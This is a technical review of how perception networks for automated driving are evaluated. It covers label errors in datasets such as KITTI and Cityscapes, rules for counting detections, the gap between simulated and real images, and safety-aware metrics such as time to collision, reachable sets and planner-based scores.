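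A separate sensor can detect what the vehicle's own sensors miss. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, describes a test in which a camera drone hovering above an intersection provided the reference data for a lidar on the ground. Aligning the two in space added about 0.1 metres of error, and synchronising their clocks added another 0.14 metres. The drone's camera could also capture road users hidden from the lidar behind a lorry, so the testers had to decide whether to count them as misses.

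Offline algorithms can look ahead in a recording, which a network in a moving car can't do. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) applied such an algorithm to whole lidar sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. The algorithm's average precision for vehicles was 84.5, compared with 74.6 for a detector that used only one frame at a time. The gap was smaller for pedestrians, at 82.9 compared with 78.0. Sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects were among the cases the algorithm still got wrong.

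In the same study, three experienced annotators relabeled five sequences. Their vehicle boxes reached an average precision of 86.5 against the published labels, compared with 85.4 for the algorithm's boxes. When the overlap threshold was raised from 0.7 to 0.8, the annotators' score fell to 60.5. Much of a detector's apparent error at the higher threshold could therefore be ordinary disagreement about where a box should end.

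A later algorithm, *DetZero* (2023), beat the human score by 3.8 points, but the paper describes the human relabelling as based on single frames, which would put people at a disadvantage. DetZero's labels also missed pedestrians that the human labels contained, including some distant ones. Testing a network with the same weakness against these labels would overstate its performance.

Labels from large vision models are cheaper still, but *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) reports that their quality changed dramatically with the choice of model and confidence threshold. *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos from around the world, includes automatic labels from the detector YOLO11x. A reviewer checked these labels on 480 frames and accepted all 1,296 boxes, a precision of 100%, but found another 423 objects without a box. Recall was 77% for people, 58% for motorcycles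 and 31% for traffic lights. If these labels served as the reference, almost every additional traffic light that a better network found would count as a false positive. The paper acknowledges that the precision may be too optimistic because the reviewer saw the detector's boxes while judging them.

### When does a detection count as correct?

Hoss's checklist covers the choices that decide whether an object counts as a true positive, a false positive or a false negative. He applies it to the drone test and to the tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public driving dataset:

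| Choice | nuScenes benchmark | Drone test |
|---|---|---|
| Area tested | Up to 40 or 50 metres, depending on the class | Roads near the centre of the intersection |
| Hidden objects | Follows from the sensor positions and labelling instructions | Removed for as long as they were even slightly hidden |
| Distance for a match | Box centres within 2 metres | Average distance between centres below 1.5 metres |
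| Classes | Must be the same | Cars only |
| Assignment | One detection per object | Several detected tracks can match one car |
| Missed frames | Each counts as a false negative | Not counted |

Hoss helped run the drone test, and the checklist revealed six choices that the original publication had left out. He concludes that nobody can define these counts objectively, because labelling, at least, always involves judgement. The counts are still useful if a team publishes its rule, because others can then repeat the count or apply the same rule to another network.

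A matching rule can also penalise a detection that would have been good enough for driving. Suppose the network detects only the rear 5 metres of a 12-metre lorry ahead. The IoU is 5/12, or 0.42, and the centres are 3.5 metres apart. With a threshold of either 0.5 for IoU or 2 metres for centre distance, the test records a missed lorry and a false detection, even though the detection gives the exact position of the lorry's rear, which the vehicle needs to stop behind it.

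The following scene shows how much these choices can matter. A camera image contains ten labelled pedestrians:

- Five are close to the car, and the network draws an accurate box around each.
- Two walk arm in arm, and the network draws one box around both. Their own boxes are 40 pixels wide and overlap by 10, so the shared box is 70 pixels wide and its IoU with each person is 40/70, or 0.57.
- One stands behind a parked car. The label covers the whole body, but the network's box covers only the visible 45%, so the IoU is 0.45.
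- Two are far away and only 30 pixels high. The network misses both.

With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the miss rate depends on the rest of the rule:

| Rule | People counted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at least 25 pixels high, one person per box | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Only people at least 40 pixels high | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Also leave out people who are more than half hidden | 7 | 1 | 14% |
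| Also let one box match several people | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The first and last rules are both defensible. The first suits a team that wants to know how early the network detects people, while the last suits an emergency brake, which must stop for two people arm in arm just as it would for one. Under the first rule, raising the IoU threshold to 0.6 would increase the miss rate to 50%, because the shared box would no longer match anyone. A team should therefore choose its rule before it sees the results.

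### How many labels are wrong?

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four widely used datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators first marked every object with a point, others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. To check the result, experts searched a sample of images for objects missing from the old or new labels.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
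|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects, before and after | 39,597 → 63,348 | 62,649 → 65,856 |
| Visible objects without an original label | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects without a new label | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Missing boxes, clear objects only | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced boxes, clear objects only | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The last two rows cover only objects at least 40 pixels high with a soft label of at least 80% for their class, and give errors as a share of the original labels. KITTI's two figures, 41.5% and 2.4%, differ so much partly because its creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled and marked them "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors in all four datasets. But for clear objects, misplaced boxes were more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

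An earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians shows the same dependence on the rule. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, estimate that between 18% and 49% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Their strictest count includes only people whom annotators clearly recognised, who were at least 40 pixels high and outside the "don't care" regions. It has 129 errors against 896 original labels, or about 13% by their formula.

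The new labels also changed how detectors scored. The first three detectors in this table had learned from each dataset's original labels, while the other three find objects from a description in words. The scores are average precision:

| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
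| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first place on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes, which is hard to reconcile with Penquitt and colleagues' description of the rankings as largely stable. A team that chose a detector by its score on the original KITTI labels would have picked RT-DETR, which scores well below Grounding DINO on the new labels.

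The likely reason is that the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore the kinds of objects its annotators left out, and the original test labels omitted them too, so these misses didn't count as errors. Missing labels probably don't explain the whole drop. If RT-DETR had found none of the added objects, its recall would have fallen by at most 37.5%, which would reduce a score of 78.5 to roughly 49, not 27. The rest of the drop may come from slight differences in box positions, because this version of average precision includes overlap thresholds of up to 0.95.

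### Why 1% wrong labels can hide a miss rate of 0.1%

Suppose a test set has 100,000 pedestrian labels, and 1% of them mark posters, shadows or other things that aren't people. The network misses 0.1% of the 99,000 real pedestrians, which is 99 people. It also correctly draws no box around the 1,000 mislabeled objects, but the test counts each of them as a miss. The measured miss rate is 1,099/100,000, or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

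The opposite error, leaving a pedestrian unlabelled, makes the network look too good. Suppose all 100,000 labels are right, but annotators left out 1% of the pedestrians in the images, another 1,010 people. If the network misses 100 labelled pedestrians and all 1,010 unlabelled ones, the measured miss rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 1.1%.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor labels can lead to both kinds of misjudgement. Knowing the share of wrong labels isn't enough to correct the result, as a formula for the first case shows:

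measured miss rate = (1 − e) · m + e · d

Here e is the share of false labels, m is the true miss rate, and d is the share of false labels around which the network draws no box. If e is 1% and the measured miss rate is 1.1%, then m is 0.1% if d is 1, but 1.1% if d is 0. Someone has to check the labels to find d.

Real label errors are often larger than 1%. The new Cityscapes labels still omit 3.8% of visible objects. If a network finds every labelled object but misses half of the omitted ones, it still misses 1.9% of all visible objects. Many of the omitted objects may be too small or too far away to affect driving, but a team would have to show that before ignoring them.

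### Relabelling the disagreements

One remedy is to recheck only the labels that disagree with the network's output. In the example with posters and shadows, reviewers would check 1,099 labels instead of 100,000, remove the 1,000 false ones, and get the correct rate of 0.1%.

Reviewing only the disagreements between the network and the labels cannot find the 1,010 unlabelled pedestrians that the network also missed. It also favours the network under test, because removing a false label removes an apparent miss, and adding a missing label turns an apparent false detection into a correct one. A team that compares two networks therefore needs to review the disagreements of both, or the comparison will favour the one it reviewed.

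Other detectors help find label errors only if they detect what the first network missed. One comparison in the study of KITTI's pedestrians included 330 label errors, of which the detector YOLOX could reveal at most 186 and Cascade R-CNN at most 260. When Penquitt and colleagues included smaller people, up to 66% of the errors remained hidden.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold reveals more label errors but creates far more review work. On Cityscapes, reviewing every Grounding DINO detection that had no matching label would have uncovered 99.6% of the label errors, but only about one in 67 of these detections pointed to a real error. Some of those hits may be accidental, since an IoU of 0.1 was enough to count as a hit. Reviewing the most confident detections first worked better than three specialised methods, but at its best setting it found only 44% of the errors, and 72% of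 its suggestions were false alarms.

Vision-language models can do some of the review. In *AutoVDC* (2025), a detector proposes suspicious labels and a vision-language model judges them. The models were good at spotting wrong classes but poor at judging box positions without additional training. They found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI, probably a small part of the total, because the later relabelling found 961 missing boxes around clear objects alone.

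Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling procedures introduced more errors than they removed. The check that required the least work asked 11 people "Is this a pedestrian?" It took 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred errors. In the larger relabelling project, suggesting a class to reviewers in advance raised that class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect on KITTI.

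To estimate how many people both the labels and the network have missed, a team can have new annotators search a random sample of images without seeing the labels or the network's output. Using two independent groups improves the estimate, because the team can then also estimate how many people both groups missed. If both groups find the same 920 people, and one finds 40 more while the other finds a different 30, the standard estimate of the number missed by both is 40 × 30 / 920, or about 1.3. However, the calculation assumes that the groups miss people independently. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for everyone to see, so the true number is probably higher.

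Researchers have yet to establish how to affordably obtain reference data that are more reliable than a good network. The most careful procedure for labeling KITTI's pedestrians took about 229 seconds of work per box, including an average of 48 answers about its content. Labeling 100,000 pedestrians this way would take more than 6,300 hours. A check of 200 images suggested that the resulting labels still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians, five times the 0.1% miss rate that a team might want to demonstrate.

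## When can simulated or generated images replace recordings?

Simulated images need no annotators. The program that draws a street scene stores the position of every pedestrian, so it can output an exact label with each image, even for someone almost hidden behind a van. Testers can also stage a scene that nobody could film safely, such as a child running in front of a moving car, and repeat it exactly. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) gives danger, cost and reproducibility as reasons for using simulation.

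A tester can also change one property and keep the rest of the scene fixed. In an experiment from the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, researchers moved a pedestrian around a street scene in the driving simulator CARLA and measured a segmentation network's IoU at each position. The network did better on nearby pedestrians, as expected, but its scores were not symmetric, so distance was not the only influence. Moving the pedestrian also changes the background behind them, so the test doesn't isolate a single visual cause.

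These advantages matter only if the network reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones. The difference is called the domain gap or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead a tester. If the simulation is easier than reality, it hides failures and creates false confidence. If the simulation contains its own errors, it causes false alarms, and engineers spend time on failures that never occur on the road. Of the 235 studies the paper surveys, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it.

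### Four ways to make a test image

| Technique | What comes from reality | What the computer adds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine rendering | At most the road layout and measured materials | All objects, the light and the camera | Exact |
| Object insertion | The recorded scene | New objects and their shadows | Exact for the new objects |
| Neural reconstruction | The shape and look of a recorded street | New camera positions, moved or deleted objects | Carried over from the recording |
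| Generative world model | Patterns learned from many recorded drives | The whole video | Need checking or adding |

A game engine computes how light from hand-built 3D models reaches a virtual camera. It gives the tester the most control and can turn the abstract test cases from a domain model into images. However, *REAP* (2026) notes that the hand-built models in CARLA look noticeably different from real objects.

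Inserting an object into a recording keeps the real street, but the object must match its surroundings in scale, light and blur. Otherwise the network may react to the edge of the pasted object. *GSAVS* (2024) places obstacles in a 3D copy of a real scene and renders both together, which avoids some of these mismatches.

To make such a copy, a program adjusts a 3D model of the street until pictures rendered from it match the recorded frames. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network gives the colour and density of each point in space, and the program adds these up along each pixel's line of sight. Gaussian splatting builds the scene from many small translucent blobs instead. With either method, the tester can then move the camera or edit the traffic. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background to allow such changes. It reports that the renderings closely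 match the recordings, but it tested this on only two sequences.

A generative world model is a network trained on recorded drives that produces new video, usually guided by earlier frames, text or a planned path. It needs no 3D model of the street, so a requested cyclist may not appear in the right place. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, ran into this problem with DALL-E 3, which generates single images. They had ChatGPT describe street photographs and DALL-E 3 generate new pictures from the descriptions, but they could not precisely control the number or position of the cars and had to label the results by hand.

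### Looking real and failing alike

A simulated image can resemble a photograph closely and still change what the network detects. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fidelity, which compare a simulated image with a real one of the same scene:

- input fidelity: the pixel values are similar;
- latent-feature fidelity: the activations inside the network are similar;
- output fidelity: the network's outputs are similar;
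- safety-aware fidelity: the network makes the same safety-relevant errors on both.

A simulated image can have nearly the same pixels as a recording and still produce a different output. Adversarial examples show that differences too small for people to see can affect a network. A simulated image may also look artificial in ways that don't affect the network at all.

Many measurements cover only the first kind of fidelity. For example, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares sensor data from simulated, mixed and real runs using 12 camera metrics and three lidar metrics, all based on pixels or geometry. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes a problem that such metrics can miss. When a detector trained on simulated lidar data also used the simulated reflection strength, it performed better in simulation but worse on real data, apparently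 because it had learned a pattern that exists only in the simulator.

To test whether failures match, researchers create a simulated counterpart for each real image, run the same unchanged network on both, and compare the results object by object. Suppose the pairs show 1,000 pedestrians:

| | Found in the simulated image | Missed in the simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real image | 860 | 40 |
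| Missed in the real image | 40 | 60 |

The network misses 100 of the 1,000 objects (10%) in the real images and the same number in the simulated ones, so comparing the totals shows no gap. The agreement rate, the share of objects that the network either finds in both images or misses in both, is 92%. But only 60 of the 100 objects missed in the real images are also missed in simulation. The network finds the other 40 in simulation, and misses 40 there that it finds in the real images. Cheng and colleagues count these 80 disagreements, leaving out objects too small to matter for safety.

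*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports 89% agreement between results on 53 rendered scenes of a car's interior and on the same scenes rebuilt in a real vehicle, with a doll as the baby. The paper concludes that simulation can serve as a reliable proxy in early testing. Whether 89% supports that depends on how often the system was wrong and how many of those errors occurred in both versions. For example, if a system were wrong on 10% of the scenes in each version and the errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would still be 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

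*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called detection agreement, which needs no labels. The measure treats the detections on the real images as the correct answers and scores the detections on the simulated images against them. It then swaps the two sets and averages the scores. Each score combines mean average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

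### How large is the gap?

Lindström and colleagues reconstructed drives from the public dataset nuScenes and ran three camera-based detectors on the real and reconstructed frames. On the reconstructed frames, mean average precision fell by more than half for FCOS3D and fell least for BEVFormer. Most of the loss came from missing or false detections, and the detectors' results on real and reconstructed frames agreed less for distant objects.

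These were favourable conditions for the reconstruction. The virtual camera stayed between positions where the real car had taken pictures, whereas a test of a new manoeuvre would need views from elsewhere. The researchers also left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural method could yet reproduce lens flare and spray. The method they used treats every road user as a rigid object, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

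*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) found a similar loss with a different method. On reconstructed frames, three detectors trained on real images reached 47.5% to 57.6% of the precision they achieved on real frames. After a second network made the reconstructed frames look more realistic, one of the detectors reached almost 70%. The remaining loss of about 30% is far too large for a tester to estimate a miss rate directly from the simulated images, although the paper presents the result as proof of the method's fidelity.

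Training the detector to tolerate the artefacts can also narrow the gap. When Lindström and colleagues trained detectors further with reconstructed images mixed in, precision on simulated images rose by 74.1% for FCOS3D and by 45.5% for a third detector, PETR, with slight losses on real images. The car must then use the retrained network too, or the test would evaluate a different network from the one on the road.

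More realistic images seem to help. Lindström and colleagues found that two common measures of image similarity, FID and LPIPS, were strong indicators of the size of the gap. Experiments with robots support this too. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), a purpose-made reconstruction gave results consistent with the real robot for nine of ten combinations of task and control software, compared with five for a default reconstruction. The default overestimated the robot's score on one task (42%, compared with 12% for the real robot) and underestimated it on another (almost zero, compared with 37%). *ReVeal* (2026) also links better reconstructions to better agreement, although the strength of the link depends on the metric.

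But the best image settings for one network may not suit another. Cheng and colleagues restyled 90 KITTI photographs to look like CARLA images, then tried different levels of contrast, brightness and sharpness. The best levels differed between detectors. For one detector, the number of disagreements on safety-relevant objects ranged from 105 to 123 across settings, so even the best setting left more than one per image. The group chose the settings and measured the result on the same 90 pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on new images.

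### Comparing the evidence behind an output

A network can also give the same output on a real image and its simulated counterpart for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by searching each image for a small pixel change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of the areas the output depends on. The mismatch score is the mean squared difference between the two images' maps. A second version of the score groups the pixels into classes such as road, sky and pole, to show which classes gained or lost influence.

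One study compared 96 KITTI photographs with counterparts from ten image generators trained to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, a game-engine copy of some KITTI drives. Three networks processed every pair, one predicting a steering angle, one marking the drivable area and one marking lane lines. In a further check on 60 pairs from other scenes, the correlation between output agreement and the mismatch score was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three networks, which is consistent with no relation. The method also detected a difference in evidence that the researchers had planted and that output agreement had missed.

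The appearance of generated images can matter little for a particular output. One of the three generators that produced badly distorted scenes had an average IoU of 0.58 between the drivable areas in the real and generated images. The baseline generator's images were much closer to their targets, but its average IoU was 0.38. A tester who looked only at this IoU would have chosen the generator with the distorted images.

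The study provides less evidence about good simulators. An IoU of 0.38 is poor agreement, and the baseline's agreement on lane lines was only 0.11 on a scale up to 1, so there were few pairs in which a network clearly gave the same output for different reasons. The mismatch score also depends on how the map is made. Two methods gave the same ranking of the generators for only one of the three networks. Safaei and colleagues tried to train better generators with the score but found no significant improvement. For now, the score seems more useful for finding suspicious pairs than for approving a simulator.

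### Do weak slices found in simulation exist on the road?

Simulation makes it easy to vary pedestrians' attributes. Abrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of synthetic data in which these attributes strongly affected detection. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a table of 24,424 pedestrian entries from the CARLA simulator. Each entry gives the network's IoU for one person, along with the person's distance, visible share of the body, size in pixels and 3D model.

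Such a table helps to separate causes. If the network does badly on one 3D model, such as a woman in a grey coat, the coat could be the reason, or the model may have happened to stand further away. A counterfactual analysis estimates what the IoU would have been if only the 3D model had been different.

Real recordings don't come with such a table. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) cuts pedestrians out of real driving images and uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to assign their attributes. It then searches for weak slices in three networks trained on real data. The paper warns that size can dominate such a search, because people who are far away or partly hidden appear small and are also hard to detect.

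Together, these experiments can't show whether weak slices carry over from simulation to real streets. The network in the CARLA studies was trained on CARLA images, while the three networks in the 2025 study were trained on recordings. A weakness for one 3D model may come from how often that model appeared in the simulated training data, and a network trained on real streets might not share it.

A direct check would run one network, trained on recordings, on both simulated and real images. Suppose ten slices are weak in simulation, and seven of them are also weak in real images. That would be good evidence for the simulation if only one of ten slices that were not weak in simulation was weak in real images, but worthless if seven were. Where recordings are scarce, the team could rebuild the simulated scenes on a test track, with the same person standing in the same place in different coats,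 much as the in-car study did in a real vehicle.

### Can a generator supply what nobody recorded?

A generator trained on recorded drives may perform worst on the rare scenes testers most need it to produce. If the recordings contain almost no wheelchair users in snow, the generator has had little chance to learn what they look like. Abrecht and colleagues note more generally that synthetic data, like collected data, can miss parts of the ODD or misrepresent how often conditions occur there.

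Many rare scenes are new combinations of familiar parts, so generated images may be able to replace recordings of them. For example, a program can place a cyclist recorded on one drive onto a bridge recorded on another. This works as long as the parts don't change each other's appearance. A bicycle on a wet road at night produces reflections and spray that are missing from separate recordings of a bicycle on a dry road and an empty wet road.

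Testers can also simulate rare objects without recording them. For example, they can build a 3D model of an overturned lorry and place it in a game engine. Abrecht and colleagues still recommend recording in varied real conditions, partly because recordings capture random details that nobody specified and that a simulator or test track may lack.

Limited variety in simulated data is also a practical problem. The detector in *UnrealEvent* (2026) was trained on game-engine data for event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole frames. On real recordings it missed about 90% of pedestrians, and the paper names the small range of pedestrian models as an important constraint. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector also missed 87% of vehicles. The paper also points to differences between simulated and real data in noise and signal density. It doesn't measure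 how a network trained on real data would perform in the same simulation.

A third reply is that general image generators are trained on far more than driving videos, so their training data probably includes horses and wheelchairs in many settings. These generators may be able to draw a rare object convincingly, but the experience with DALL-E 3 suggests that putting it in the right place is harder.

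None of the three replies solves the problem that a scene nobody has recorded has no real counterpart to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that fidelity measured on paired scenes carries over to new ones, which they had not yet tested. A team could test this assumption by removing all recordings of one condition, such as snow, from the generator's training data, generating snow scenes to match the held-back recordings, and checking whether the network fails on the same pedestrians in both. Success with several held-back conditions would give some reason to trust the generator on a condition that nobody has recorded.

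### Using simulated failures as evidence

A team can use a failure in simulation, like a failure on an altered image, to decide what to record next. A low simulated failure rate is much harder to use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (2022), Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 experts. Several said that real-world tests were still indispensable, and one knew of no supplier that would guarantee its simulation was good enough to replace them.

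Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, offer a way to use simulated results without assuming that the simulator is accurate. The team needs some real scenes with simulated counterparts, plus many additional simulated scenes:

estimate = real average + β · (average of additional simulated scenes − average of paired simulated scenes)

The factor β is larger when the real and simulated results are closely related. Suppose a network misses 10% of pedestrians in the real scenes, 12% in their simulated counterparts and 15% in the additional simulated scenes. The additional scenes are apparently harder, so with β = 0.5 the estimate rises to 10% + 0.5 × (15% − 12%) = 11.5%. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

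Researchers at NVIDIA tested whether simulated scenes could replace some real ones, using the company's own neural reconstruction simulator. They report that 138 pairs of real and simulated intersection scenes, plus 781 additional simulated scenes, estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real scenes would have. The simulator is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, probably in part because the simulator reconstructs recorded traffic, which largely determines how close the other vehicles come. In the researchers' test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs barely reduced the number of real runs needed.

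Missed pedestrians would probably fall between these extremes. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, the agreement rate is 92%, but the correlation ρ between real and simulated misses is 0.56. Even with unlimited simulated scenes, the method can therefore increase the effective number of real images by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.45.

The method also requires that the additional scenes come from the same mix of conditions as the real ones. Staged dangerous scenes do not meet this requirement, though they are a main reason for using simulation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the method estimates only averages.

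Researchers have not settled what evidence would let a simulated failure rate count in a safety case. A plausible minimum would be paired tests for every slice the argument relies on, with limits for hidden failures and false alarms that the team sets in advance. The team would have to repeat these tests for each new version of the network, since the gap differs so much between networks. But the better the network, the harder it is to collect enough real failures. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the team needs about 100,000 real pedestrians to find 100 misses and check whether the simulation reproduces them. By then, the team has already made most of the recordings that the simulation was supposed to replace. Pairing only difficult scenes, where misses are common, would reduce the effort, but the team would then have to show that the simulator is just as faithful in ordinary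 scenes.

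## Which perception errors matter for driving safely?

An automated car is driving through a town at 50 km/h when its perception network misses two pedestrians, one stepping into the lane 25 metres ahead and the other on the pavement 25 metres behind. Only the first pedestrian is in danger, but recall counts both misses equally.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses *criticality* to mean how necessary it is to perceive an object to avoid a dangerous situation. Safety-aware metrics include criticality in the score. Some estimate it from distance alone, and others by computing what the car would have done if the network had made no error.

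### Weighting by distance or time

The simplest approach gives each labelled object a weight w:

weighted recall = (sum of w over the objects found) / (sum of w over all objects)

With w = 1/distance, a pedestrian at 10 metres has a weight of 0.1 and one at 50 metres has a weight of 0.02. A network that finds only the nearer pedestrian has a weighted recall of 0.1/0.12, or 83%, and one that finds only the farther pedestrian has 17%. Plain recall is 50% for both. *From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, 2021) found in experiments with the CARLA simulator that a network's IoU for pedestrians fell linearly with distance, and proposed a first relevance metric on that basis.

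Distance can't separate the two pedestrians in the opening example, because both are 25 metres away. Time to collision (TTC) can:

TTC = distance / closing speed

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the car reaches the person ahead in 1.8 seconds. It is moving away from the person behind, so it will not hit them and the weight can be zero.

### Objects the car could reach

This formula assumes that everyone keeps moving as they do now. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they start walking, so the formula gives no warning before then. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) therefore uses reachable sets, which contain all the places a road user could reach within a given time. It defines the TTC as the first moment when the car's set and the pedestrian's set intersect.

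Suppose a person stands 4 metres to the side of the car's path and can accelerate at 2 m/s². They cover ½ · 2 · t² metres in t seconds, so they need two seconds to reach the path. A car 20 metres away at 50 km/h passes after 1.4 seconds, before the person arrives. At the same speed, a car 40 metres away needs 2.9 seconds, so a collision is possible. The metric therefore leaves out the person at 20 metres and counts the person at 40 metres, whereas distance weighting would give more weight to the nearer person.

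How many perception errors count as critical depends heavily on how much movement the tester allows for. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting movement, using the errors of three detection pipelines. With reachable sets, which cover every position a vehicle could reach, 98% of the missed vehicles remained in the evaluation and 2,946 counted as critical or worse. With a single predicted path for each vehicle, 2% remained and 47 counted as critical or worse.

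Neither number is an accurate count of real dangers. About 90% of the missed cars that the first version rated as critical were off the car's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. Many were probably oncoming vehicles in other lanes, which the method can't rule out because it uses no map. The second version may miss collisions that could happen if a road user later changes direction. Hoss warns of the same risk when testers exclude whole areas beside the road, because a pedestrian there may be running towards the intersection.

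Other metrics use different criteria for which errors matter. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines collision-relevant zones using RSS, a set of formal rules for safe distances, and also includes how long a detection takes. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only objects that are not hidden and have a significant effect on the planned motion. *EPSM* (2025) combines criticality with the severity of the possible collision. For pedestrians, it estimates severity with a model based on real accidents.

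### Comparing the plans

The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Planner-centred metrics compare the plan it produces from the network's output with the plan it produces from the reference scene. An error that doesn't change the plan doesn't affect the score.

One such metric, PKL, suits planners that assign a probability p to each possible position x of the car at each future time t:

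PKL = Σ_t Σ_x p(x, t | reference) · ln [ p(x, t | reference) / p(x, t | network output) ]

In a simplified example, the planner can only brake or drive on. Given the reference scene, it assigns braking a probability of 0.9. If the network misses the person ahead, the probability falls to 0.2, and the score is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Missing the person behind leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the score is zero. Nobody has to choose a weight for distance or speed, because the planner already reacts to both.

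Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, ask the planner about objects that may not exist. They insert a hypothetical object at many positions x in a scene S and record where it would change the planner's action π:

Z(S) = { x : π(S with an object at x) ≠ π(S) }

For a simple braking controller, Z is a corridor in front of the car that changes with speed. It is empty if the car is already braking as hard as it can. The group uses it to decide which parts of an image a detector should examine at high resolution. On three driving datasets, this method led to the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. A tester could use the same corridor to mark where a missed detection would have mattered.

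Planner-centred metrics have two weaknesses. First, a different planner may react to different objects, so the list of dangerous errors changes with every major update of the planning software. Second, these metrics can overlook a missed object when another object requires the same action. If a cyclist and a pedestrian are both in the lane and each requires hard braking, missing the pedestrian doesn't change the plan, so the metric records no harm, although the same miss would be fatal if the cyclist weren't there. To avoid this in their own method, Pham Cong and colleagues check every detection that would on its own justify the current action.

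### Do these metrics predict collisions?

In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues combined reachable sets with the outputs of RetinaNet, a common detector, on recorded drives from the Argoverse dataset. They found that even a fairly simple measure, time to collision (TTC), could identify potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed. Some failures persisted after a tracker, which links detections across frames, had processed the output. Two networks with comparable scores on ordinary metrics differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios.

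That is a good reason to look beyond recall, but RetinaNet never controlled the recorded cars, so the study can't show which of the detector's failures would have led to a collision. To find out, researchers need a simulation in which the car acts on the detector's output.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report such a comparison from their earlier work. Their score, USC, checks whether a predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car:

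USC = (share of the object's visible area that the box covers) × (distance ratio)

The distance ratio falls below 1 if the box is further away than the object. (The paper's formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, but its description requires the smaller.) Suppose a lorry is straight ahead at 20 metres, and the network draws a box of the right size at 22 metres. The box looks smaller and covers (20/22)², or 83%, of the lorry's visible area. The distance ratio is 20/22, or 0.91, so USC is 0.75. A box at 18 metres is also 2 metres off, but it scores 1 because the car would stop too early instead of too late.

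Across detectors, the correlation between each metric and the collision rate in simulation was as follows (signs removed):

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS, the overall detection score of nuScenes | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and USC | 0.925 |

USC alone was hardly better than NDS. The gain came from combining them, which makes sense because a detector could get a perfect USC by drawing every box too close, and NDS penalises that. The strength of the evidence for this gain depends on the number of detectors. With ten, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.806 would run from about 0.36 to 0.95, which includes 0.925.

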